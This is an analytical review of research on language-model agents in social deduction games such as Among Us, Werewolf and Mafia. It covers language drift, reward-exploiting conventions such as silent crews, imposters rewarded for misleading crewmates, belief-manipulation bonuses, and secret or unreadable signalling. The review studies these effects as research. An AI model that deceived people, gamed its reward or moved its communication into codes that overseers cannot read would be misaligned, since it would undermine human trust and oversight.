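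The weight needs careful tuning because its effect is exponential. Suppose "qx" brings 0.1 more reward than "Green", perhaps because the other crewmates have started to react to it. For a single choice like this, the best compromise gives each token a probability proportional to π₀ × exp(reward/λ). With λ at 0.05, the model would write "qx" 7% of the time. This would rise to 60% at 0.02 and to almost 100% at 0.01. If the weight is too high, the crewmates may keep voting as badly as the base model.

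Random tokens differ from a private code, which could help players who shared it keep winning more games. These models stopped improving. Noise is a likely cause of the random tokens, because training pushes the probabilities of words in arbitrary directions if the reward barely depends on the wording. Once messages are meaningless, the speaking reward has no useful messages to reinforce.

### Better German from worse English

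Researchers call this kind of change language drift, and observed it well before they trained language models on social deduction games. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained models to bargain over books, hats and balls. The models first imitated 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised bargaining for points. When both negotiators learned from this practice, their language diverged from human language. The researchers therefore let only one of them learn, and gave it one update on human dialogues after every four updates on scoring points.

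This kept the language fairly stable. The agent's perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.5 to 5.9, and its average score against the fixed partner rose from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10. But its score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3, because more negotiations ended without a deal. The agent seems to have learned, in part, how to beat that particular partner.

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured drift more directly. One model translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. The first model's reward depended only on the probability the second model assigned to the correct German sentence. BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation, rose from 16.3 to 24.5 for the German but fell from 27.2 to 12.4 for the English. One French-to-English model came to use "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test sentences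 where a child appeared.

Most of the improvement in German did not require the first model's English to change. When Lee and colleagues froze that model, the second model still reached 22.4 by adapting to it.

Lee and colleagues then added a reward for messages that a separate language model considered likely English. The English score recovered to between 21.6 and 25.1, depending on the texts that model had learned from, and the German score rose further, to around 27. But likely English can still have the wrong meaning. They point out that "democracy is a political system" would satisfy such a constraint even if the intended message was "2 elephants and 1 lion". When they also rewarded messages that matched a picture of the scene, the English score rose by another one to two points, and they saw no more substitutions like "punk".

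The KL penalty in *Among Us* has the same weakness as the reward for likely English. "Green killed Red" is an ordinary sentence about the game, so the penalty is small whether or not Green killed anyone.

A model's actions can also drift away from what it says. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this kind of drift, where an agent agrees to one trade and then makes another, from lost grammar ("is cat?" for "is it a cat?") and changed word meanings. In the paper's remedy, a copy of the model trains briefly on the task and writes a set of messages, which the original then learns to imitate for a limited number of steps. The cycle repeats with a new copy. Limited imitation should pass on regular patterns more easily than isolated quirks.

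In a small test game, a sender described objects with five properties, using one word per property. Lu and colleagues' method beat ordinary reward training both at the task and at keeping the words' original meanings. It needs no human conversations after the initial training, which would suit a game without human transcripts. However, in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that it made the model assign lower probability to human sentences. The main alternative, which mixes reward training with continued practice on human text, tended to collapse late in training, so they combined the two methods.

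### Drift in newer models

Recent evidence on drift comes mostly from models that train alone. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, rewarded three small models for correct answers to school maths problems. They then showed other models parts of each model's written reasoning, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer the reasoning would reach.

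Llama and Gemma could solve almost none of the problems at first, and their reasoning was harder to follow when they learned it from reward than when they learned it by imitating worked solutions. Separately trained copies of the same model also had more trouble following one another's reasoning, so it had apparently drifted differently in each run. Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no drift. The base model in *Among Us* started out more like Llama and Gemma, since it seldom identified the imposter.

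Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach, but they do not test this experimentally. Drift in the theorem is an imperfect measure of lost readability because it covers the reasoning and the answer together. People give some probability to wrong answers, so a model that became certain of the right answer would count as having drifted without limit, even if it explained itself in perfect English.

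A crewmate needs listeners to understand it, unlike a model solving maths problems. That might slow drift away from natural language, but it does not guarantee English, because listeners who train alongside the speaker can adapt to whatever it says. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) makes this point about agents trained for joint performance, citing the translation experiment. In a recent case, He and colleagues got endless text when one model controlled both Werewolf teams. Jiang and colleagues use a quality filter in their Werewolf system.

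### A crew that says nothing

The KL penalty for a blank message is small because a newline ends a player's turn, so a silent crewmate is penalized for only one unusual token. If the base model opens a message with a newline 5% of the time, a trained model that always does so is penalized only 0.15 per turn.

When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates at the same time, the crewmates sometimes learned to output only newlines, so only the imposter spoke and everyone voted for the speaker. Silence also satisfies the listening and speaking signals. Suppose Pink, Yellow and Blue have this habit, and Green, the imposter, always talks. Nobody has seen anything useful, so each crewmate starts by suspecting the other three players equally. The table shows how strongly each crewmate believes that Green is the imposter.

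| Event | Pink | Yellow | Blue | Sum of beliefs | Reward to the silent player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | – |
| Pink stays silent | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Yellow stays silent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Blue stays silent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Three blank lines take the crew from guesswork to certainty. No discussion, however eloquent, could earn more from the same starting point.

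Crews also learned to wait in the starting room. An imposter who killed someone there would be seen, and one who left would give itself away. The crewmates completed no tasks this way, but they could win without doing so.

Crews with habits like these won nearly every game in the first round of training, when the imposter was a fixed policy that went on talking and moving as before. Both habits are conventions. Silence identifies a crewmate only because all the crewmates have learned to be silent and the imposter hasn't. Starting every message with "banana" would have worked just as well. An imposter who also stays quiet and waits with the others no longer stands out.

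Sarkar and colleagues solved this by freezing one crewmate, which always followed the listening-only policy and never learned the crew's habits. Suppose Blue is the frozen crewmate. Blue and Green now both talk while Pink and Yellow stay silent, so Pink and Yellow can clear each other but have to guess which of the other two is the impostor. Blue learns nothing from their silence. The sum of beliefs reaches only 1.33 instead of 3, and Pink and Yellow may well vote out Blue.

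Silence still helps a little, because it leaves two suspects instead of three. If the imposter kills Blue first, the convention works perfectly again among the survivors. But speaking now has an advantage, because a report that Green left the room where the body was can persuade Blue too. The frozen crewmate also disrupts the waiting habit. It has never learned where to go, so it may well wander off. Leaving the room then no longer identifies the imposter, who can follow Blue out and kill it unseen.

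The frozen crewmate probably also helps keep the wording stable. It learned to interpret messages from the base model, so it should respond best to that kind of English. Like the fixed partner in the bargaining experiment, it carries the risk that the other players learn what works on one particular listener. Sarkar and colleagues say that freezing fixed the problem, but they do not report how often the conventions appeared with and without a frozen crewmate.

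### Partners from another training run

Pairing agents that trained separately can expose a convention. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the 1-point levers and always score 1. Agents from separate runs will have settled on the same lever only one time in nine, so they average 0.11 points. Strangers do much better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both tell apart from the rest.

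Other-Play finds this solution by training each agent with a partner that has the same policy but sees the game under different labels:

maximise the average over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

Here J is the expected reward, π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. If one player's third lever is the other's seventh, the players can no longer coordinate by always pulling the third.

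Hu and colleagues tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Ordinary agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with the partner they had trained with, but 2.52 with partners from other training runs. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second". Shuffling the colours during training raised the score with unfamiliar partners to 15.32 and barely changed the score with familiar ones.

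Adding a prediction task helped even more. Agents that also had to predict whether each card was playable scored 17.65 with unfamiliar partners when trained without shuffling, and 22.07 when trained with it. Hu and colleagues think the task encouraged the agents to rely on actual information about the cards. The listening loss might have a similar effect in *Among Us*, though it did not prevent the silence. In games with 20 people from a board game club, an agent trained with both shuffling and the prediction task averaged 15.75, compared with 9.15 for an earlier agent that trained only with itself.

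Other-Play would not have solved the problem of the silent crewmates. Shuffling the players' names stops a crew from agreeing always to trust Pink, but "vote for whoever speaks" works under any names, so the crew needed a partner that behaved differently. Other-Play also requires someone to specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged, and finding them can be computationally hard. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this requirement by training agents in levels, each of which learns to play well with the level below. Hu and colleagues had tried that idea without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the levels at the same time.

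Sharing a language does not remove the problem. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave untrained language models a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. If Bob doesn't know what the light means, using it earns 0 points on average, while letting him see the animal guarantees 5.

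Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, treated "light on" as usually meaning a cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, treated it as naturally meaning a dog. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made things worse. GPT-5.2 had paid to show the animal about 75% of the time. After being told this, it paid only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light whether it saw a cat or a dog. Each model could explain its choice in clear English, but neither could find out how the other interpreted the light.

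### Moves in place of words

The third failure came from using one network for both moving and talking. Reinforcement learning makes a move's token more likely when the move leads to reward. A general rise in the probability of these tokens does no harm on the map, where the model can choose only legal moves. In a discussion, however, the model can choose any printable token, so move tokens started to appear among the words.

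Sarkar and colleagues countered this by also training the model to predict what it would observe next:

L = −λ log π(oₜ₊₁ | τₜ, aₜ)

After Pink walks north and reads "You see Player Green leaving", the loss is large if the model gave those words a low probability. Each word of an observation therefore trains the model to expect ordinary language next rather than another move. The KL penalty also discourages stray move tokens, but its weight is 0.05, while this loss has a weight of 1.0.

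The loss also trains the model to remember its surroundings, because predicting who will be in a room requires keeping track of where people went. In the 1.5-billion-parameter listening-only model, the reported error in predicting observations fell from 2.4 to 0.28. The paper calls these figures perplexities, but a perplexity cannot be below 1. If they are average log losses, the model's uncertainty fell from the equivalent of about 11 equally likely tokens to about 1.3.

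As a side effect, messages start to resemble the observations that the other players have read many times. But the model can also write a plausible observation of something that nobody saw. In one of the paper's sample discussions, Red announces that the crewmates have found Purple's body, although Purple is alive and has just spoken. Another message breaks off after "There are currently more Crewmates", which sounds like one of the program's announcements.

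### What readable talk allows

Natural language lets players outside the training group take part. Another model or a person can understand "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)" without first learning a code, and anyone with the game's records can check whether Green was there. Outsiders could not understand or check a blank line or the word "punk" used with a secret meaning.

Readers still have to be sure that the words have kept their meanings. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing this by showing agents the same events and checking whether they apply a term the same way. Agents then use only the terms that pass, and repeat the test later in case the meanings have shifted. This method reduced disagreement among fine-tuned language models by 51%. In *Among Us*, a similar test could show trained and untrained players the same recorded scenes and ask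 which scenes count as "leaving the room".

A message can be false even when its words keep their usual meanings. In another of Sarkar and colleagues' samples, Yellow says, "I'm Player Orange, Player Red knew Player Orange. Player Orange killed Player Red." Yellow is not Orange, and Red is alive and speaks again a moment later. The message is ordinary English, so the KL penalty does little to discourage it. Orange really was the imposter, so the speaking reward may even have encouraged it.

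## Training against imposters who learn to mislead

The silent crewmates won nearly every game because their imposter was a fixed policy that kept talking. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, and exploiting one opponent's weakness can raise it as much as reasoning well about evidence. A high win rate against a fixed imposter doesn't show which of these a crew has learned.

The crewmates whose win rate doubled under the full method had trained only against a fixed imposter. Zhang and colleagues also trained their villagers against fixed werewolves.

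### Taking turns to adapt

Sarkar and colleagues therefore used iterated self-play, in which each side trains against an earlier version of the other. The crewmates first learn to beat the fixed imposter. An imposter then learns to beat those crewmates, new crewmates learn to beat that imposter, and so on. One crewmate keeps the listening-only policy throughout.

The imposter's loss is

L = L(outcome) + λ₂ R(speaking)

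The imposter's loss adds the speaking reward that the crewmates' loss subtracts, so the imposter gains when its message makes the crewmates less sure of the truth. This loss has no listening term because the imposter already knows every role. Its outcome term still includes the KL penalty.

The reversed reward counts only the imposter's own messages, so the imposter can earn reward even as suspicion grows. Suppose Green is the imposter and the crewmates' beliefs in Green's guilt sum to 0.9. Pink's accusation raises the sum to 1.4, and Green's reply lowers it to 1.1. Yellow then raises it to 1.6, and Green lowers it to 1.3. Green has earned 0.6, although the sum has risen by 0.4 overall. Green's best message at each turn is still the one that lowers suspicion most, but only the reward for winning trains Green to avoid attracting suspicion.

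### Two lines on a graph

Players who take turns learning to beat each other don't always get better at the game. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if one player starts with rock, the other learns paper, the first switches to scissors, and the second switches to rock, which starts the cycle again.

An exploitability curve can show this. In Sarkar and colleagues' version, the lower line shows how often the current crewmates win against an imposter trained specifically to beat them. The upper line shows how often crewmates trained specifically to beat the current imposter win. In rock-paper-scissors, with a tie counting as half a win, the lines would be at 0 and 1 if each player always repeated a single move. If both players chose each move a third of the time, the lines would meet at 0.5, because neither player could gain by changing strategy.

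A silent crew would have a very low worst-case win rate, since an imposter could learn to stay silent too. The fully trained crewmates did much better in the standard game, where their win rate settled between 0.51 and 0.56 after a few rounds, depending on the random seed.

Most of the improvement came early, when the lower line jumped between the untrained crewmates and those from the first round, who had never met an imposter trained against them. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the crewmates' strategies are very robust, because adversarial training of the imposter did not significantly reduce the crewmates' performance.

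That conclusion depends on how good the trained imposters were. The lower line should show the result against the best possible imposter, but the experiment could only use the best one that training found. A better imposter would lower that line and better crewmates would raise the upper one, so the measured gap is smaller than the real gap. Two weak learners could therefore produce lines that almost meet.

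The imposters may have been weak, because they used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and were rewarded for lowering suspicion, which is not quite the same as winning. The test also covered only one imposter per game, a few rounds of training and three random seeds. The crewmates withstood the imposters that this method could produce, which is a harder test than facing a fixed opponent, but a more capable liar might still mislead them.

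### Counter-accusation and imitation

The trained imposters tried to shift blame by accusing another crewmate in return. They also imitated the way crewmates talked, which sometimes fooled the crewmates.

An imposter's attempt to mislead can be simple. In one of Sarkar and colleagues' sample discussions, Yellow says, "I vote Player Orange", and Orange, the imposter, answers, "I vote Player Yellow". In another, Green says that the other crewmates are suspicious of Blue, and Pink says it hopes to remain a trusted player. Blue, the imposter, copies both statements, saying that the other crewmates are suspicious of Pink and adding, "It's my hope to remain the Imposter". The group votes out the imposter in both games.

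A third sample is supposed to show a successful deception. Pink, the imposter, accuses Orange, and the only other crewmate, Purple, helps vote Orange out. But before the vote, Purple had named Pink as the imposter and accused Pink of killing Orange, who was still alive. We can't tell from the sample whether Pink's accusation changed Purple's mind or Purple's vote had little to do with Purple's own statements.

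Crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to support claims made by other players, which sometimes helped the imposter. This habit is often sensible. Suppose Pink has seen nothing and suspects Yellow, Blue and Green equally, and then Yellow accuses Blue. Suppose also that an innocent Yellow names the imposter 60% of the time and each of the other two players 20% of the time, while a guilty Yellow accuses a crewmate at random. Blue is then guilty with probability 0.53, so agreeing with Yellow is better than guessing, even though Yellow is the imposter in 29% of these cases.

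Even imposters controlled by the base model imitated crewmates to some extent when they played against strong crews. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text it has just read. An imposter who speaks after several crewmates has examples to copy, so some of the imitation needs no training in deception. It is hard to tell how much the reversed reward added to it without counts of how often each kind of imposter imitated crewmates.

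### Misleading without words

The reversed reward applies only to what the imposter says. An imposter can also mislead others by standing still, as if it were doing a task, but it must learn to do this from the reward for winning.

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, had already rewarded agents for misleading actions in a game where players can communicate only by moving and shooting. Blue soldiers try to drag a general to safety, a red soldier tries to find and kill him, and a green soldier harvests trees. Players have limited vision, and the blue soldiers need one another's help but don't know who is on which side.

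Their method, Bayesian belief manipulation, gives the red soldier a bonus for actions that should make others less likely to think it is red. For each observer, the bonus is −log ρ, where

ρ = π*(a | h) / Σ π_z(a | h) P(z)

Here π* is the policy of the soldier's true role, π_z is the policy of role z, and P(z) is the soldier's estimate of the probability the observer assigns to role z. The history h is the soldier's estimate of what the observer thinks the soldier has seen. An action earns a positive bonus if the soldier's true role would choose it less often than an average player would.

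For example, a blue observer in a game with one red, one green and four blue soldiers might start by believing that another soldier is red with probability 0.2, green with probability 0.2 and blue with probability 0.6. If red and green soldiers would each take a certain action 10% of the time, and blue soldiers 50% of the time, ρ is 0.1/0.34, or 0.29. A red soldier that takes this action gets a bonus of 1.22, because the observer's suspicion that it is red should fall from 0.2 to 0.06. An action that red soldiers take 50% of the time and the others 10% of the time would instead raise that suspicion to 0.56 and give the soldier a penalty of 1.02.

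The history matters because the same action can look different to different observers. Shooting towards the general looks very suspicious if blue knows that the red soldier has seen him, but it may reveal little if blue doesn't know the general is there.

The speaking reward in *Among Us* uses changes in the crewmates' actual probabilities. Belief manipulation instead uses the deceiver's estimate of what an observer would infer, assuming the observer applies Bayes' rule, so the deceiver could earn a bonus without deceiving anyone. To learn these estimates, the deceiver also needs information from the other agents during training, but not during play.

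Aitchison and colleagues set the bonus at roughly a quarter of the red agents' reward, so that winning still mattered most. They report that the bonus helped the red agents deceive other agents and improved their performance. Like the reversed speaking reward, it rewards deception directly, so these results don't show whether a reward for winning alone would have produced the same behaviour.

### When opponents can copy everything

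Discussion has a theoretical limit against opponents who imitate perfectly. In *Mafia*, Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) analysed a version of the game with no special roles and no accidental clues in anyone's behaviour. Mafia members can follow whatever strategy the citizens use until they hold a majority, so the citizens can't do better than remove a random player each day.

Players can guarantee a random choice if everyone announces a number at the same time. They add the numbers, divide the sum by the number of players, and use the remainder to identify whom to vote out. If they announced their numbers in turn, a mafia member who spoke last could choose a number that would select a citizen.

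When votes are random, the mafia and the citizens have comparable chances of winning if the number of mafia members is proportional to the square root of the number of players. In simulations by Braverman and colleagues, an even game needed about 0.643√R mafia members among R players, or about 64 in a town of 10,000. Random votes rarely hit such a small group, while the mafia removes another citizen every night. By the time only a quarter of the town is left, about half the mafia typically remains.

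*A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) argues that Braverman and colleagues' main theorem fails under its stated conditions, but supports their conclusion with almost tight bounds on the chance of winning.

*A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (Migdał, 2010) calculates a single hidden opponent's exact odds of winning by multiplying its chances of surviving each vote. With four players, the odds are 3/4 × 1/2, or 3/8. In a five-player game of *Among Us*, the crew has only one vote before a second murder can end the game. If the crew ejected one of the four survivors at random, it would win 25% of the time, not counting wins from finishing tasks.

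The trained crewmates won about twice as often as that, though some of their wins may have come from tasks.

Real evidence lets a group get past the limit. Braverman and colleagues show that with even one detective, who secretly checks one player's role each night, the mafia must make up a fixed share of a large town to have a reasonable chance of winning. The detective's most useful discoveries are confirmed citizens. The detective sends each of them an encrypted list of the others, then asks to be voted out, which proves that the detective was telling the truth. The citizens on the list can then coordinate their votes, much as the mafia does at night.

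In *Among Us*, a crewmate who was with Red during the murder knows that Red is innocent, and that knowledge may help the crew as much as an accusation. But the crewmate usually can't prove it, and an imposter can invent the same alibi. Inventing an alibi is still riskier for the imposter than copying a crewmate's phrasing, because another player may have seen what really happened.

### Secret signals and private messages

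*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines a more general standard for good play, called a hidden-role equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the majority uses the joint strategy that wins most often against opponents who know that strategy and respond as well as possible. The lower line of an exploitability curve is meant to estimate this win rate.

The order in which the sides choose their strategies matters. If the hidden side had to choose first, the majority could agree on a passphrase that the hidden side didn't know, and anyone who failed to say it would be exposed. The usual result for two-player zero-sum games is that neither side gains from choosing second. Carminati and colleagues argue that the passphrase strategy makes this impossible in any nontrivial hidden-role game.

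This makes the *Among Us* curves harder to interpret. In the upper line, the crewmates train against a fixed imposter, which is the situation in which a passphrase works. The crew's silence was one example of such a passphrase. With unrestricted messages and perfect learning, the lines should stay apart even if both sides played as well as they could. They probably came close in Sarkar and colleagues' experiment because the frozen crewmate could not learn a passphrase and the KL penalty discouraged strange ones. The curves therefore apply to a game in which secret signals are hard to establish.

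Private messages can also raise a group's chance of winning. In an example from Carminati and colleagues, five players each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. One of them is secretly an opponent, and the other four win only if all five choices match. Without communication, the four win 1 game in 16. Public discussion doesn't help, because the opponent hears the plan and chooses the other number. With private messages, the group can guess who the opponent is and leave that player out of the plan, which raises its chance of winning to 1 in 6.

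Public discussion can be enough to identify a loyal player if the loyal players hold complementary information. Suppose two loyal players and one opponent must elect a loyal player. If the loyal players know only that they themselves are loyal, they can win at most two games in three, because the opponent can imitate them. Now suppose one loyal player has an A on their card and the other has a B, and both announce their letters. If the opponent claims A, two players have claimed A and only one has claimed B, so the player who claimed B must be loyal. The loyal side can now win every time, even though nobody started with any information about the other players.

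Carminati and colleagues can efficiently calculate the best result if players can send private messages, the number of players is fixed, and the hidden side is a coordinated minority. With only public messages, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. They used the structure of *Avalon* to find exact equilibria for games with five and six players. We have no comparable value for Sarkar and colleagues' version of *Among Us*, so we can't tell how far a win rate of 0.51 to 0.56 is from the best possible.

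Carminati and colleagues expect optimal players to use techniques such as cryptographic protocols, so the best strategy may not involve recognisable conversation. A crew that has to speak English could therefore do worse than the equilibrium even if the imposters never deceive it.

### Opponents from many teams

An imposter trained from the same base model as the crew may share the crew's weaknesses, so opponents built by other people are a useful test. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 944 agents from 76 teams, which included a track for Secret Mafia. Each six-player game had two mafia members, a doctor, a detective and two ordinary villagers.

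The leading trained agents in the track learned by imitation rather than by reinforcement learning. The top team using models with fewer than 9 billion parameters trained Qwen3-8B on games played by a larger model. Before training, adding a memory of the game and written guesses about each player's role had lowered the model's win rate from 25% to 16.7%. Training then raised it to 45%.

Another team, DeceptionNet, tried self-play with PPO and abandoned it. In its system, a small policy chose whom to accuse or support, and a separate program turned that choice into words. During self-play, the policy became steadily worse than the version trained only by imitation. The team blamed several problems, including invalid actions, changing opponents and a language model that leaked players' roles, which gave the policy false clues. Its system differed from Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates, but the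 result shows that letting both sides adapt doesn't reliably produce stronger players.

The most successful reinforcement learning entry, from a team called In2AI, avoided self-play. The team trained one 8-billion-parameter model against a larger model given varied instructions, then added several frontier models as opponents. The entry came first in both divisions of a separate track, ahead of agents that used GPT-5. That track did not include Secret Mafia, and the team made many other design choices, so the result doesn't show that varied opponents would make better crewmates.

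The Secret Mafia rankings are weak evidence of which agents could deceive or detect deception. The top agent in the small-model division saw an opponent make an error in 129 of its 130 games, and 61 games ended because an opponent forfeited. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the expected eight to 12. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rankings mostly reflect which agents survived other players' mistakes.

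The mafia still had a clear advantage. One team raised its agents' win rate as villagers from 16% to 60% by improving how they organised and reasoned about the game, while their win rate as mafia stayed between 88% and 96%. Several teams found that their models were reluctant to lie outright as mafia. Mafia players may not need to deceive well when the villagers are poor at identifying them.

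## Systems that use human games or choose from prepared utterances

Sarkar and colleagues trained their crewmates without human demonstrations, meaning records of people playing the game. The base model had still learned English from text that people wrote. To make the problem easier, some other researchers let a language model write several possible messages and use reinforcement learning only to choose among them. Others start from games that people played.

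### Choosing among three messages

A language model can identify the best strategy and still fail to follow it. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play rock-paper-scissors 100 times. Each time it correctly concluded that it should choose at random, but it chose rock so often that an opponent could win more often than lose by always playing paper.

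Their Werewolf agent therefore leaves the final choice to a separate, much smaller network. The game has seven players: two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor who can protect one player each night, and three ordinary villagers. Before the agent speaks, GPT-3.5 sorts what has happened into facts, probable truths and probable lies, and guesses everyone's role. It then writes three messages, one at a time, under instructions to make each strategically different from the others. In one example, a werewolf's options are to claim to be the Seer and accuse a player, to cast suspicion on two others, or to say little and watch.

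The small network converts the situation and the three messages into vectors. The better a message's vector matches the situation's, the more likely the agent is to send it. The language model stays fixed while the network learns from a reward of +100 for a win or −100 for a loss, plus small rewards for events such as a correct vote. Its training partners include earlier versions of itself and six language-model players with set styles, such as a quiet follower or an aggressive accuser.

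Xu and colleagues recruited 160 people to test the agent. When it joined six human players, it won 52% of games, the same as a person in that seat. An agent without the small network won 42%. The agent had never trained with people. The participants knew which players were AI, so the test doesn't show whether the agent could pass for a person.

Choosing better messages contributed little to these wins. Against the full agent, a version that used the network only for votes and night actions won 28% of its games as villagers and 66% as werewolves. When the network also chose the messages, the rates were 30% and 70%, differences within the margins of error. Without the network, they fell to 22% and 61%. Xu and colleagues suggest that villagers can simply be honest, while werewolves need convincing stories.

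Discussion was still essential, since villagers who said nothing won only 6% of games, but GPT-3.5's messages already provided most of the benefit. The network could not help if all three candidate messages were poor. However, it works with other language models without retraining, and it raised GPT-4's win rate from 23% to 35%.

### Choosing a tactic

A policy trained with reinforcement learning can also choose what kind of message to send before the language model writes it. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained such a policy for One Night Werewolf in *Learning to Discuss Strategically*. It chooses whether to give evidence, accuse someone or defend someone, and whether to do so honestly or deceptively. The language model then writes a message that fits the chosen tactic.

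They first analysed a game with two werewolves and a Robber, who may secretly swap cards with either of them. In the equilibria they found, the Robber's expected payoff depends only on the probability the werewolves assign to no swap having taken place. The Robber is certain to lose if this probability is 1/4 and certain to win if it is 1/2. Discussion that changes the werewolves' beliefs can therefore decide the game. However, the analysis takes these beliefs as given and doesn't explain why the werewolves would believe someone who gains by misleading them.

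Generating messages during training would have been too slow, so the policy learned from 1,800 choices of tactic in 120 recorded games between copies of GPT-4. The training method, conservative Q-learning, estimates how much each tactic helps a player win. It lowers its estimates for tactics that seldom appear in the records, so that the policy doesn't rely on untested choices. In these records, players who began as werewolves chose a deceptive tactic about 75% of the time, while Seers did so less than 2% of the time.

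The table shows how often one player won five-player games when Gemini wrote its messages.

| How the player chose a tactic | Against Gemini | Against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 70% | 50% |
| Gemini chose | 62% | 37% |
| Random choice | 37% | 32% |
| No tactic | 40% | 32% |

Each figure comes from 30 games, so the learned policy's lead over Gemini's own choices is only about two games in the first column and four in the second. Choosing a sensible tactic helped against Gemini, but there is little evidence that learning improved the choice.

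A named tactic makes the agent's intention easy to see. In one game, a Robber had swapped cards and become a werewolf. The policy chose deceptive evidence as the tactic, and the agent claimed to have checked Player 2 and found that they were not a werewolf. An agent without the policy announced its swap. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-made list of tactics depends heavily on the game, and suggest extracting tactics automatically from game records.

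### LSPO: finding strategies in the model's own messages

Latent space policy optimization (LSPO) does something similar. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, group a model's messages into a small number of strategies, work out when to use each one, and then retrain the model to follow the result. They used Llama-3-8B in the same seven-player version of Werewolf and went through this loop three times:

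1. **Play.** The model plays 1,000 games against itself. Each time a player speaks, the model writes three strategically different messages, and the program sends one at random.
2. **Group.** Another model converts every message into a vector of 1,536 numbers that reflects its meaning. A standard clustering method then groups messages with similar vectors, separately for each role. The first round has three groups for werewolves and two for every other role, and each later round adds one.
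3. **Solve.** The program replaces free discussion with a choice between groups. This makes the game small enough for counterfactual regret minimization, a method that researchers have used for poker.
4. **Retrain.** The program returns to the sets of three messages and ranks them by how well their groups did in the simplified game. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the model more likely to write the better messages and less likely to write the worse ones.
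5. **Repeat.** The retrained model plays another 1,000 games, and its messages form new groups.

The third step depends on regret, which measures how much better a player would have done by choosing a particular group:

Rₜ(a) = Rₜ₋₁(a) + u(a) − u(σ)

Here u(a) is the payoff from always choosing group *a* in that situation, and u(σ) is the payoff from the player's current mixture of choices. In the next mixture, each group with positive regret gets a probability proportional to that regret, and the other groups get zero. Suppose a werewolf's regret is 3 for claiming to be the Seer, 1 for posing as a villager and −2 for admitting its role. It will then claim to be the Seer 75% of the time, pose as a villager 25% and never admit its role.

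The paper says that retraining favours messages with *lower* regret, which is probably a slip or a change of sign. By the paper's own formula, this would teach the werewolf to confess, and the trained werewolves did the opposite. In the first round, one of their three groups of messages accidentally revealed the speaker as a werewolf. That group later disappeared, and new ones contained invented Seer results and defences of the other werewolf. By the third round, the Seer was asking all the villagers to vote for the same suspect. The program adds a group each round, so the growing number of groups is not itself evidence of more varied play.

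The next table shows how each round's model did against the model from the third round.

| Round | Wins as werewolves | Wins as village | Village's accuracy in identifying werewolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 18% | 59% |
| 2 | 63% | 23% | 66% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% | 72% |

The reported uncertainties in the win rates are 9 to 13 percentage points, so the improvement is fairly convincing for werewolves and less convincing for the village. LSPO's lead over the earlier agent that chose among three messages was only four points as werewolves and two as the village.

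Grouping also discards information. Even in the third round, werewolves have only five groups and each other role has four. If "Player 3 is a werewolf" and "Player 5 is a werewolf" fall into the same group, they count as the same move in the simplified game, and retraining doesn't favor the true accusation.

### Learning from people

Cicero, an earlier system that Meta built in 2022 to play the negotiation board game Diplomacy, separates strategy from wording. One part, trained with reinforcement learning, chose its moves, and a language model trained on messages between human players wrote messages to support them. According to Jin and colleagues, Cicero reached human-level performance.

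This division suits Diplomacy because players negotiate about a fixed set of moves on a board, whereas much of the strategy in Werewolf lies in what players say. Xu and colleagues tested a Cicero-like Werewolf agent that chose from 13 ready-made intentions, such as "claim to be a Seer". Against LSPO, it won 66% of games as the werewolves and 21% as the village, slightly worse than LSPO did against itself. But the imitation had no human messages to learn from, so this result is only weak evidence of how useful such messages were to Cicero.

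*Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 331 human Werewolf games for training. The seventeen experienced players who provided them wrote down the reasons for their votes, speeches and night actions. A 72-billion-parameter language model first learned to imitate these records, along with strategy guides and explanations of the game's jargon. It then played with and against various other models.

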